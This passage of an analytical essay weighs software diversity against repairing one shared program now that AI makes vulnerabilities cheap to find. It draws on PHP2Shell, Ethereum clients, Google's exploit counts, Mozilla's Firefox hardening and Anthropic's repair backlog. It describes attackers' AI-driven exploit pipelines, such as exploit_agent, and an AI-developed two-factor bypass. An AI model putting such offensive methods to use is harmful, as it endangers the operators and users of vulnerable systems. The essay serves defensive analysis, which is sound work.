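Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, uses coordinated AI agents to look for bugs in its protocol code. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* reports that most of the findings were false, and that checking which ones were real took much more work than producing them.

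One of the real bugs was in gossipsub, the part of the networking library libp2p that passes messages between nodes. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34219 libp2p-gossipsub* places it in the Rust version of the library, where a specially made message could crash the program. Clients that use versions in other languages would not have this bug. But the Ethereum client Lighthouse is written in Rust, so a flaw in the Rust version can matter more to Ethereum than the number of versions suggests.

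Independent clients also make bugs easier to find. In *Trust No Single Witness*, Shastry explains that the Foundation's security team compares how different clients handle the same input and treats any disagreement as a sign of a bug. The team can't just declare one client correct, and even the executable specification is incomplete and fallible.

An attacker can download the clients and make the same comparison, which neither attackers nor defenders could do in a monoculture. A disagreement between clients is easy to detect automatically, and Heelan thought an AI agent needs this kind of check. The disagreement may also be directly useful to the attacker, since an input that two clients handle differently could split the network.

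### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, the flaws went back to version 5.4 and could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. About 69.7% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

Those sites have a lot of design diversity, since they run WordPress, Drupal, Joomla, Magento and many other programs from separate teams. But The Hacker News explains that the flaws were in the PHP runtime, which executes all of those programs, so a site was exposed even if its own code was secure. In some server configurations, an exploit takes effect before any of the site's code runs. PHP also runs the web interfaces of many network appliances, as a security specialist points out in Information Age's *Hackers exploit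 critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

News of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, identifiers for the flaws began circulating on October 20. That evening the security company Calif, which had helped find the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The fixes came out the next day at 14:00 UTC. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. The number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

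Many of these attempts probably weren't attacks. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and the senders labeled about a third of them as defensive, for example as authorized checks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of published exploits for the flaws did not work.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had confirmed real-world exploitation by October 26, and one researcher recorded an attacker running code on a honeypot, a decoy server made easy to attack. There was less evidence of damage. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell to break into a European government. Even without a confirmed break-in, the monoculture caused disruption, as French public administrations, the University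 of Vienna and others took websites offline while they waited for fixes or installed them.

Address randomization may have held back the first attacks. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security partly credits it for the lack of successful exploitation, because attackers have to get past it remotely and most public exploits did not do so reliably. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement. The Czech report *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, from Root.cz, says VulnCheck had already built an exploit that got past randomization by combining the two flaws. As with earlier memory leaks, an attacker has to build such a bypass only once.

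Repairs spread much more slowly than news of the flaws. Nearly a week after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services with a repaired version and 32.5 million with a vulnerable one. It could not see the version of another 60 million. Some of the apparently vulnerable services may have been safe, since Linux distributors often repair a program without changing its version number. Others had no official repair because the PHP developers no longer support version 8.1 or earlier.

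A flaw in WordPress had caused a similar alarm in July. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) says the company's researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in about ten hours, for about $25 of computing, and that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of websites. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, the $25 is the price of a successful search, but a thousand searches at that price would cost only $25,000.

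### Two teams that found the same flaws

Two groups found PHP2Shell in August. According to the newsletter AI Central (2026), Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and researchers at Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently a few days later with Gemini 4 Argon. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that people had suggested such an attack as early as 2004 but could not make one work.

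Two groups found the flaws within days of each other after many years in which nobody had reported them, which suggests that anyone with a strong enough model could by then find them. A third group could have done so in the two months before the repairs. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the release, but does not know whether the attacker found them independently or learned of them from someone else.

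Rediscovery can also help defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 50. If the two searches are independent, about 25 of the attacker's flaws will still work after the defender has repaired everything it found. If both searches find the same 50, none will. The more the searches overlap, the more of the attacker's flaws the repairs remove. But the attacker can use all 50 until users install the repairs, and most of the PHP services whose version was visible were still unrepaired a week later.

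It is unclear how often separate searches find the same flaws. AI Central reports that in June the startup depthfirst found 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000, after Anthropic had spent about ten times as much searching the same program. Coincidences like PHP2Shell, where separate teams find the same flaw, also get more attention than cases where teams find different ones.

Calif and Hacktron each rebuilt the WordPress attack within a weekend, according to Securonix, but only after it was disclosed. Their work shows how quickly others can turn a disclosure into an exploit, but it is weaker evidence of how likely they were to find the flaw themselves.

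### Which exploits attackers use

If cheap exploits had made rare software worth attacking, attackers should by now be building more exploits for smaller groups of machines. Google's counts are a place to look for this. They distinguish zero-days, which attackers use before the vendor has released a repair, from n-days, which they start using after disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages for exploited flaws and zero-days, and subtraction gives the rest:

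| Average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Other exploited flaws | 2.5 | 7 |

GTIG suggests that most of the growth came from n-days, perhaps because AI tools help attackers analyze patches and published exploits. On these averages, n-days account for about 60% of the increase. The increase in zero-days depends heavily on August, when there were 22. Without that month, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten a month, only slightly above the 2023 rate. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives annual totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), GTIG also cautions that vendors' disclosure schedules and single campaigns can shift such small monthly numbers.

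These figures count flaws rather than victims, so they would rise in the same way whether attackers ran more large campaigns or switched to many small ones. Individual cases provide more information about the size of the targets, and in most of them attackers used one exploit widely.

Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in the remote-access software BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), a German report, describes a campaign against hundreds of organizations that exploited two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut four days after their disclosure, probably with the help of a language model.

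In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' growing use of AI to exploit vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits* quotes Google as saying that criminals had a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI" and planned to use it in a mass attack. This was the first zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI. Google said it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the exploit bypassed the two-factor login of a popular open-source administration tool by taking advantage of a mistaken assumption about trust.

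Artificial diversity and address randomization probably would not have stopped that exploit or the BeyondTrust one, which makes the server run commands the attacker supplies. A separately written product might have stopped them.

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November it had found one, called exploit_agent, which compares popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update repaired, writes an exploit and runs it. Google calls this automated vulnerability discovery, but the vendor has already found the flaw in every case. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026), Google says language models suit this work because the attacker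 has only a few sources to study, such as code versions and release notes, while a zero-day requires a broader search.

Attackers show some signs of adapting to individual targets. IT-Administrator reports that attack tools now use language models to write single-use payloads and change tactics in response to the target. These tools could make it profitable to attack smaller groups of machines, but Google's published cases do not include a campaign aimed at rare software.

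That is roughly what the cost models predict for an attacker with limited capacity, who would attack the most valuable variants first. Rare software may not stay safe when capacity becomes cheaper. GTIG considers the price of good models one of the main barriers for attackers, but some already break into companies' cloud accounts and use or resell their access to AI. IT-Administrator gives black-market prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 30 million tokens that Heelan allowed for each exploit would cost between $3 and $750.

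### Attacks that need no AI

Many attackers have little reason to develop new exploits. In May 2026, the former FBI cybersecurity official Cynthia Kaiser said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* that most threats still did not rely on AI and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour without it. In September, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every group probably uses AI in some capacity. Both claims can be true, since an attacker who uses AI to write emails may not need it to break in.

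Even in the November cases, Google found that attackers mostly relied on unpatched systems and on stolen credentials, which work no matter which software variant the target runs. In one case from the spring, an attacker used AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours.

GTIG saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. This is consistent with Florêncio and Herley's point that most feasible attacks never happen. The other vulnerabilities may be too hard to exploit or not worth the trouble, but attackers may also be using some of them unnoticed.

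The attacks on record are also unlikely to be typical. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and the AI tools Google has seen in use are noisy, which makes them easier to detect. A careful attacker who builds one exploit for one rare system would be much less likely to appear in these counts, although AI should encourage such attacks by making exploits easier to adapt.

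Attacks that diversity prevented leave no record, because an attacker who decides that a rare product isn't worth the effort never sends anything for a defender to count. Comparing attack rates on common and rare products doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the products also differ in quality, in the value of their users' data and in how closely people monitor them. Accidental failures allow a better comparison. When the Nethermind client failed in 2024, 8% of Ethereum's validators went offline. The same bug in a client used by 84% of validators would have taken that share offline.

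## What it costs defenders to maintain many variants or repair one program

Diversity costs defenders as well as attackers, and defenders bear the cost of every variant whether or not anyone attacks it. To judge whether diversity is worthwhile, we therefore need to know how much one more variant costs each side.

### Slower programs

A diversified program usually runs more slowly than the original, for example because the processor has to execute the filler instructions. The size of the slowdown depends on the method:

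| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Compiler inserts filler everywhere | 5% on average, up to 25% |
| Compiler inserts less filler in busy code | about 1% |
| Tool rewrites the finished binary | 5% to 13% |
| Tool rewrites Java code as the program generates it | 8% |
| The same tool on JavaScript tests in V8 | 3.5 times as long |
| Compiler inserts random memory reads | up to 8 times as long |

The 25% figure comes from *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Neisius and colleagues, 2013), and the last row comes from *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024). The random memory reads in that row defend against attackers who learn secrets by timing a program. Larsen and colleagues give the other figures. They reached 1% by measuring which parts of a program run most often and putting less filler there. This leaves an attacker up to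 30% more gadgets than uniform filler does, but uniform filler leaves very few. If it leaves 50 of 100,000 gadgets, the faster version leaves at most 65.

Larsen and colleagues thought companies would accept only defenses that barely slow programs down, because slower code drains batteries and raises data-center bills. Stack canaries, which companies did adopt, slow programs by less than 1% on average. By that standard, only the compiler that spares frequently run code keeps the slowdown small enough.

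### Building, testing and updating variants

Making the variants costs little. Larsen and colleagues cut the time to build a variant of Firefox 17 from 101 minutes to 25 by doing the work shared by all variants once and saving the result. If a cloud machine rents for 10 cents an hour, that lowers the cost of a build from about 17 cents to 4. Franz's estimate of nine cents falls between the two. At nine cents, a new build every month costs $1.08 a year per computer. A 1% slowdown on a server that costs $1,000 a year to run would cost about $10 a year, roughly nine times as much as the builds. The same slowdown would cost almost nothing on a home computer that sits idle most of the day.

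The vendor has to build the variants. If each user's computer rewrote the program instead, the file would no longer match the vendor's digital signature, which users rely on to know that nobody has tampered with it.

The larger difficulty is that ordinary software maintenance relies on every user running the same binary. When a program crashes, it sends the vendor a report that includes the memory address where it failed, and reports with the same address point to the same bug. If each user has a unique binary, the same bug produces different addresses, so the vendor must translate each one back to the original code without letting attackers use the translation service to learn the layout of a victim's binary.

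Updates have a similar problem, because a small patch made for one binary doesn't work on another. The vendor can send every user a complete new copy, which also changes the layout but uses more data. Or it can make a patch for each user, but then it needs the seed, the random number that produced that user's variant. An attacker who stole the seeds could rebuild every victim's binary and practice on it offline. Larsen and colleagues suggest storing half of each seed on the user's computer and half in the cloud, so an attacker would need to steal both.

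Vendors also test a release before millions of people install it, but they can't test a million different binaries. Larsen and colleagues recommend testing several variants and trusting the compiler for the rest, since the changes are simple. The diversifying compiler needs upkeep too. The version that *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries* describes was still based on an old release of LLVM, the compiler framework it extends.

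In 2014, Larsen and colleagues expected diversified software to be on sale within three years. In 2026, Ciocarlie and colleagues still listed reasons why software diversity and moving-target defenses are not widely deployed: systems must change faster than attackers adapt, few people have the expertise, a method designed for one system rarely suits another, and nobody has a general way to balance security against speed and compatibility. They did not list the price of computing. They suggested that AI agents could help by analyzing each system and designing variants for it, but did not build such an agent.

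### Why the ratio of the two prices matters

In the earlier cost model, when live cost is negligible, the number of variants needed to deter an attacker who wants money is Nw/a, the total value of the machines divided by the cost of one adaptation. If each variant costs the defender v, the smallest bill that deters the attacker is

nv = Nw × (v/a)

The defender must therefore spend the total prize multiplied by the ratio of the two prices. If AI reduces both v and a by a factor of ten, the defender still spends the same amount, because it needs ten times as many variants but each costs a tenth as much.

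The table applies this to a million machines worth $10 each. The nine cents is Franz's estimate, the $30 is Heelan's price for an AI-written exploit, and the $20,000 for a separate program is roughly what Carlini and colleagues paid to search OpenBSD. The other prices are invented. The table assumes that separate programs share no flaws, so the attacker's price for each one is the cost of finding a new flaw.

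| Variants | Defender pays for each | Attacker pays for each | Number needed | Defender's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, human attacker | $0.09 | $20,000 | 500 | $45 |
| Automatic, AI attacker | $0.09 | $30 | 333,000 | $30,000 |
| Separate, human authors | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 500 | $500 million |
| Separate, AI authors | $5,000 | $20,000 | 500 | $2.5 million |

Cheap exploits raise the defender's cost of generating variants automatically from $45 to $30,000 per release, which is still worth paying to protect machines worth $10 million to an attacker.

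If human authors wrote each program separately, the ratio would reverse. The defender would spend $50 for every dollar the attacker spends, and the total bill would be 50 times the prize.

Using AI to write the programs might reverse it again, but the last row is optimistic. It includes only the cost of writing the first version of each program, not of repairs or new features. It also assumes that a flaw in a program written for $5,000 is as expensive to find as one in OpenBSD. If an attacker could find one for $500, the defender would need 20,000 programs at a total cost of $100 million. Versions written by AI models also share some mistakes, which lowers the attacker's cost further.

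An organization that buys a second operating system has to learn how to run it, even though it doesn't pay to write it. Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report by Geer and colleagues, raised this objection in a 2010 essay on Schneier on Security. He thought that running two systems would cost less than twice as much as running one, because some of the expertise overlaps, but that a single system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. In an earlier interview with eWeek, he had given a simpler reason why diversity was rare: "monoculture is attractive because it is cheaper." The analyst Gartenberg, quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, said that a company with several operating systems has to deal with the security problems of all of them.

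### Searching one program thoroughly

When AI makes flaws cheap to find, defenders can also find and repair them in one shared program instead of maintaining many variants. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, argues for this approach. Mozilla writes that browser makers had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate exploits, and tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Attackers had the advantage because they could spend months of skilled work looking for a single flaw that automatic tools had missed. If machines can find every flaw that skilled people can, defenders can find those flaws too, and Mozilla argues that the number of flaws is finite.

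A simple model shows what this argument implies about diversity. Suppose every program has 100 exploitable flaws, no two programs share a flaw, and each search has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. The defender can run only ten searches and repairs every flaw they find. The defender could either run one program on all the machines and search it ten times, or divide the machines equally among ten programs and search each once.

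| | One program | Ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired | about 100 | about 500 |
| Flaws left | 0.1 on average | about 500 |
| Attacker makes one search | 5% chance of taking every machine | takes 10% of machines |
| Attacker searches ten times, covering every program | 9% chance of taking every machine | takes every machine |

With ten programs, the defender does five times as much repair work and still leaves 50 flaws in each. Repairing a single program is better on average against both attackers, but it leaves a small chance of losing everything at once.

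This argument counts only against design diversity. Artificial variants are built from the same source code, so even if a vendor gives every user a different binary, defenders can search that code for vulnerabilities once, repair it and build new variants from it.

### The repairs to Firefox

Mozilla has tried concentrating on repairing one program, Firefox. After Claude Opus 4.6 helped it fix 22 security bugs in version 148, Mozilla built a system in which copies of a model each search one file and must produce a test case that demonstrates any bug they report. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs for version 150 using this system. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox releases in April fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

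Some of the bugs were very old, including one that had been in the code for 20 years. Years of automatic testing had missed another, in which a web page could overflow a 16-bit number in the layout code by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. These ratings don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of memory errors could be exploitable and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker would also need to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

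More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's work, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla says other projects may be able to reuse the part of its system that searches for bugs, but the process around it, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes, has to suit each program. A defender with ten separate programs would need ten such processes and ten teams who know the code.

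The flaws in Firefox may be finite, but Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden ones. Its advisory for version 154 (Mozilla, 2026) still lists a group of high-impact bugs found internally, some of which showed evidence of memory corruption. Developers also add new flaws as they add code, so Mozilla plans to scan each change when it enters the program.

### Repairs that lag behind discovery

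The model above assumed that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Outside well-staffed projects such as Firefox, this has not happened. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its searches of open-source software, as of November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
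| Repaired | 629 |

By November, developers had repaired about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had reported only 13% of its candidate flaws. Anthropic says human review limits how many it can report. In late May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 repairs. Between then and November, Anthropic reported six to seven flaws for every one that developers repaired, so the backlog grew. The comparison is approximate because the November totals leave out many duplicates that earlier totals included (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

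The 12% probably understates the share of important flaws that developers will eventually repair. Some reports were recent, and developers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Others may not describe serious flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, in many cases because developers had asked it to. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the developers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way.

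In September, Garrity compared Anthropic's claim of 421 repairs with the company's public ledger, which listed only 202. Schneier had complained in June on his blog, Schneier on Security, that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

By May 22, according to Anthropic, open-source developers had repaired 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. A repair took two weeks on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects usually relying on volunteers for repairs.

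Slow repair changes the result of the model. If defenders repair only 12% of the flaws they find, about 88 of the 100 flaws in the shared program remain after ten searches. An attacker who searches it once is then practically certain to find one and take every machine. With ten programs, one search still gives the attacker only 10% of the machines. Diversity is therefore most useful between a flaw's discovery and its repair, and against attackers who lack the resources to search every program.

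More programs also create more repair work. If the same few volunteers have to maintain a second program, repairs to both may take longer. Artificial diversity adds less work because one correction to the source code repairs every variant, but the vendor then has to rebuild and deliver them all.

### Custom programs written by AI

Schneier came to view diversity more favorably when he considered how AI might change the cost of writing software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) imagines people asking an AI system for a program, such as a spreadsheet, when they need one and perhaps deleting it afterward. He considers the resulting variety of code an advantage for defenders. An outside attacker usually has no copy of a custom program to study, and a flaw in a short-lived program is useful only until the program is deleted.

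Some of his objections from 2010 would be weaker in this future. He had objected that two variants are little better than one, but AI could write thousands, and each would cost less to write. Another objection still holds. Computers with the same operating system already differ in their firewalls, settings and antivirus software, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Custom software would therefore add to existing diversity rather than replace a perfect monoculture.

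Two of the older objections remain. Programs must use common standards to communicate, and an attacker who only needs a way into a network can choose its weakest program. The second is a serious problem for custom software because, according to Schneier, the programs that AI writes today are generally full of vulnerabilities. He also expects attackers to concentrate on open-source libraries, and custom programs that include the same library share its flaws.

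In his essay, he also recognizes the value of concentration. Defenders who share software can share the cost of searching it for flaws, while the owner of a custom program may have to pay for the whole search alone. Searching a small program might not cost much. Xiao and colleagues paid an average of $1.22 to check a smart contract, and a company could check its own programs at a similar price if they are as short. Repair is likely to be harder. Schneier is more confident that AI can find flaws than that it can write reliable patches, because a patch needs broader testing and understanding. A person who asked for a program without being able to read it would have to rely on the AI system for both.

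### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can sometimes make a whole type of flaw impossible instead of finding flaws one at a time. Mozilla did this on a small scale in Firefox. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes, and security researchers had found several ways to escape the browser's sandbox by altering the prototypes in its privileged process. Mozilla froze those prototypes by default instead of repairing each case separately. It later found in the logs of its AI searches that the models had tried this route many times and failed. An attacker can't get past such a change by paying for more searches of the same kind.

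Memory-safe languages such as Rust do something similar for buffer overflows and other memory errors, because they normally prevent a program from reading or writing outside its permitted memory. Anthropic's dashboard gives some idea of how much this would help: about two-thirds of the roughly 95 public CVE records it lists for flaws found by Anthropic's models are labeled as memory errors of this kind. The rest include flaws that let someone log in without a password or forge certificates, which can occur in any language. The proportion of memory errors depends on which programs Anthropic chose to search, and would be lower for web applications.

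Artificial diversity targets largely the same two-thirds, but it leaves the memory error in the program, so an attacker who learns the layout can still use it. Removing the error leaves the attacker nothing to adapt to a new layout, and that protection lasts however easy exploits become to find. Defenders also don't have to build extra variants or translate their crash reports.

The obstacle to replacing old code with memory-safe code has been the work of rewriting it. Mozilla helped lead the move to Rust but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code. Ciocarlie and colleagues similarly say that old code survives because translating it takes more human effort than the benefit justifies, and each program needs its own translation. They expect AI agents to reduce that effort. If they are right, the money for a second, separately written program might be better spent on replacing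 the first with a memory-safe one. A full rewrite can introduce new logic errors, but so can writing a second program, and the rewrite leaves only one program to maintain.

Formal proof can rule out mistakes of logic as well as memory errors. Engineers state in mathematical language what a program must do, then use software to check a proof that the program always does it. Researchers have verified the seL4 operating-system kernel and the TLS 1.3 protocol, which protects web connections, but few other systems. Most standards exist only in ordinary language, and translating one into mathematics takes much work by people who understand both. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that AI agents could draft these translations for people to review. That review would be essential, because if a translation omits a requirement, such as asking for a password, the proof can be correct and the program still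 unsafe.
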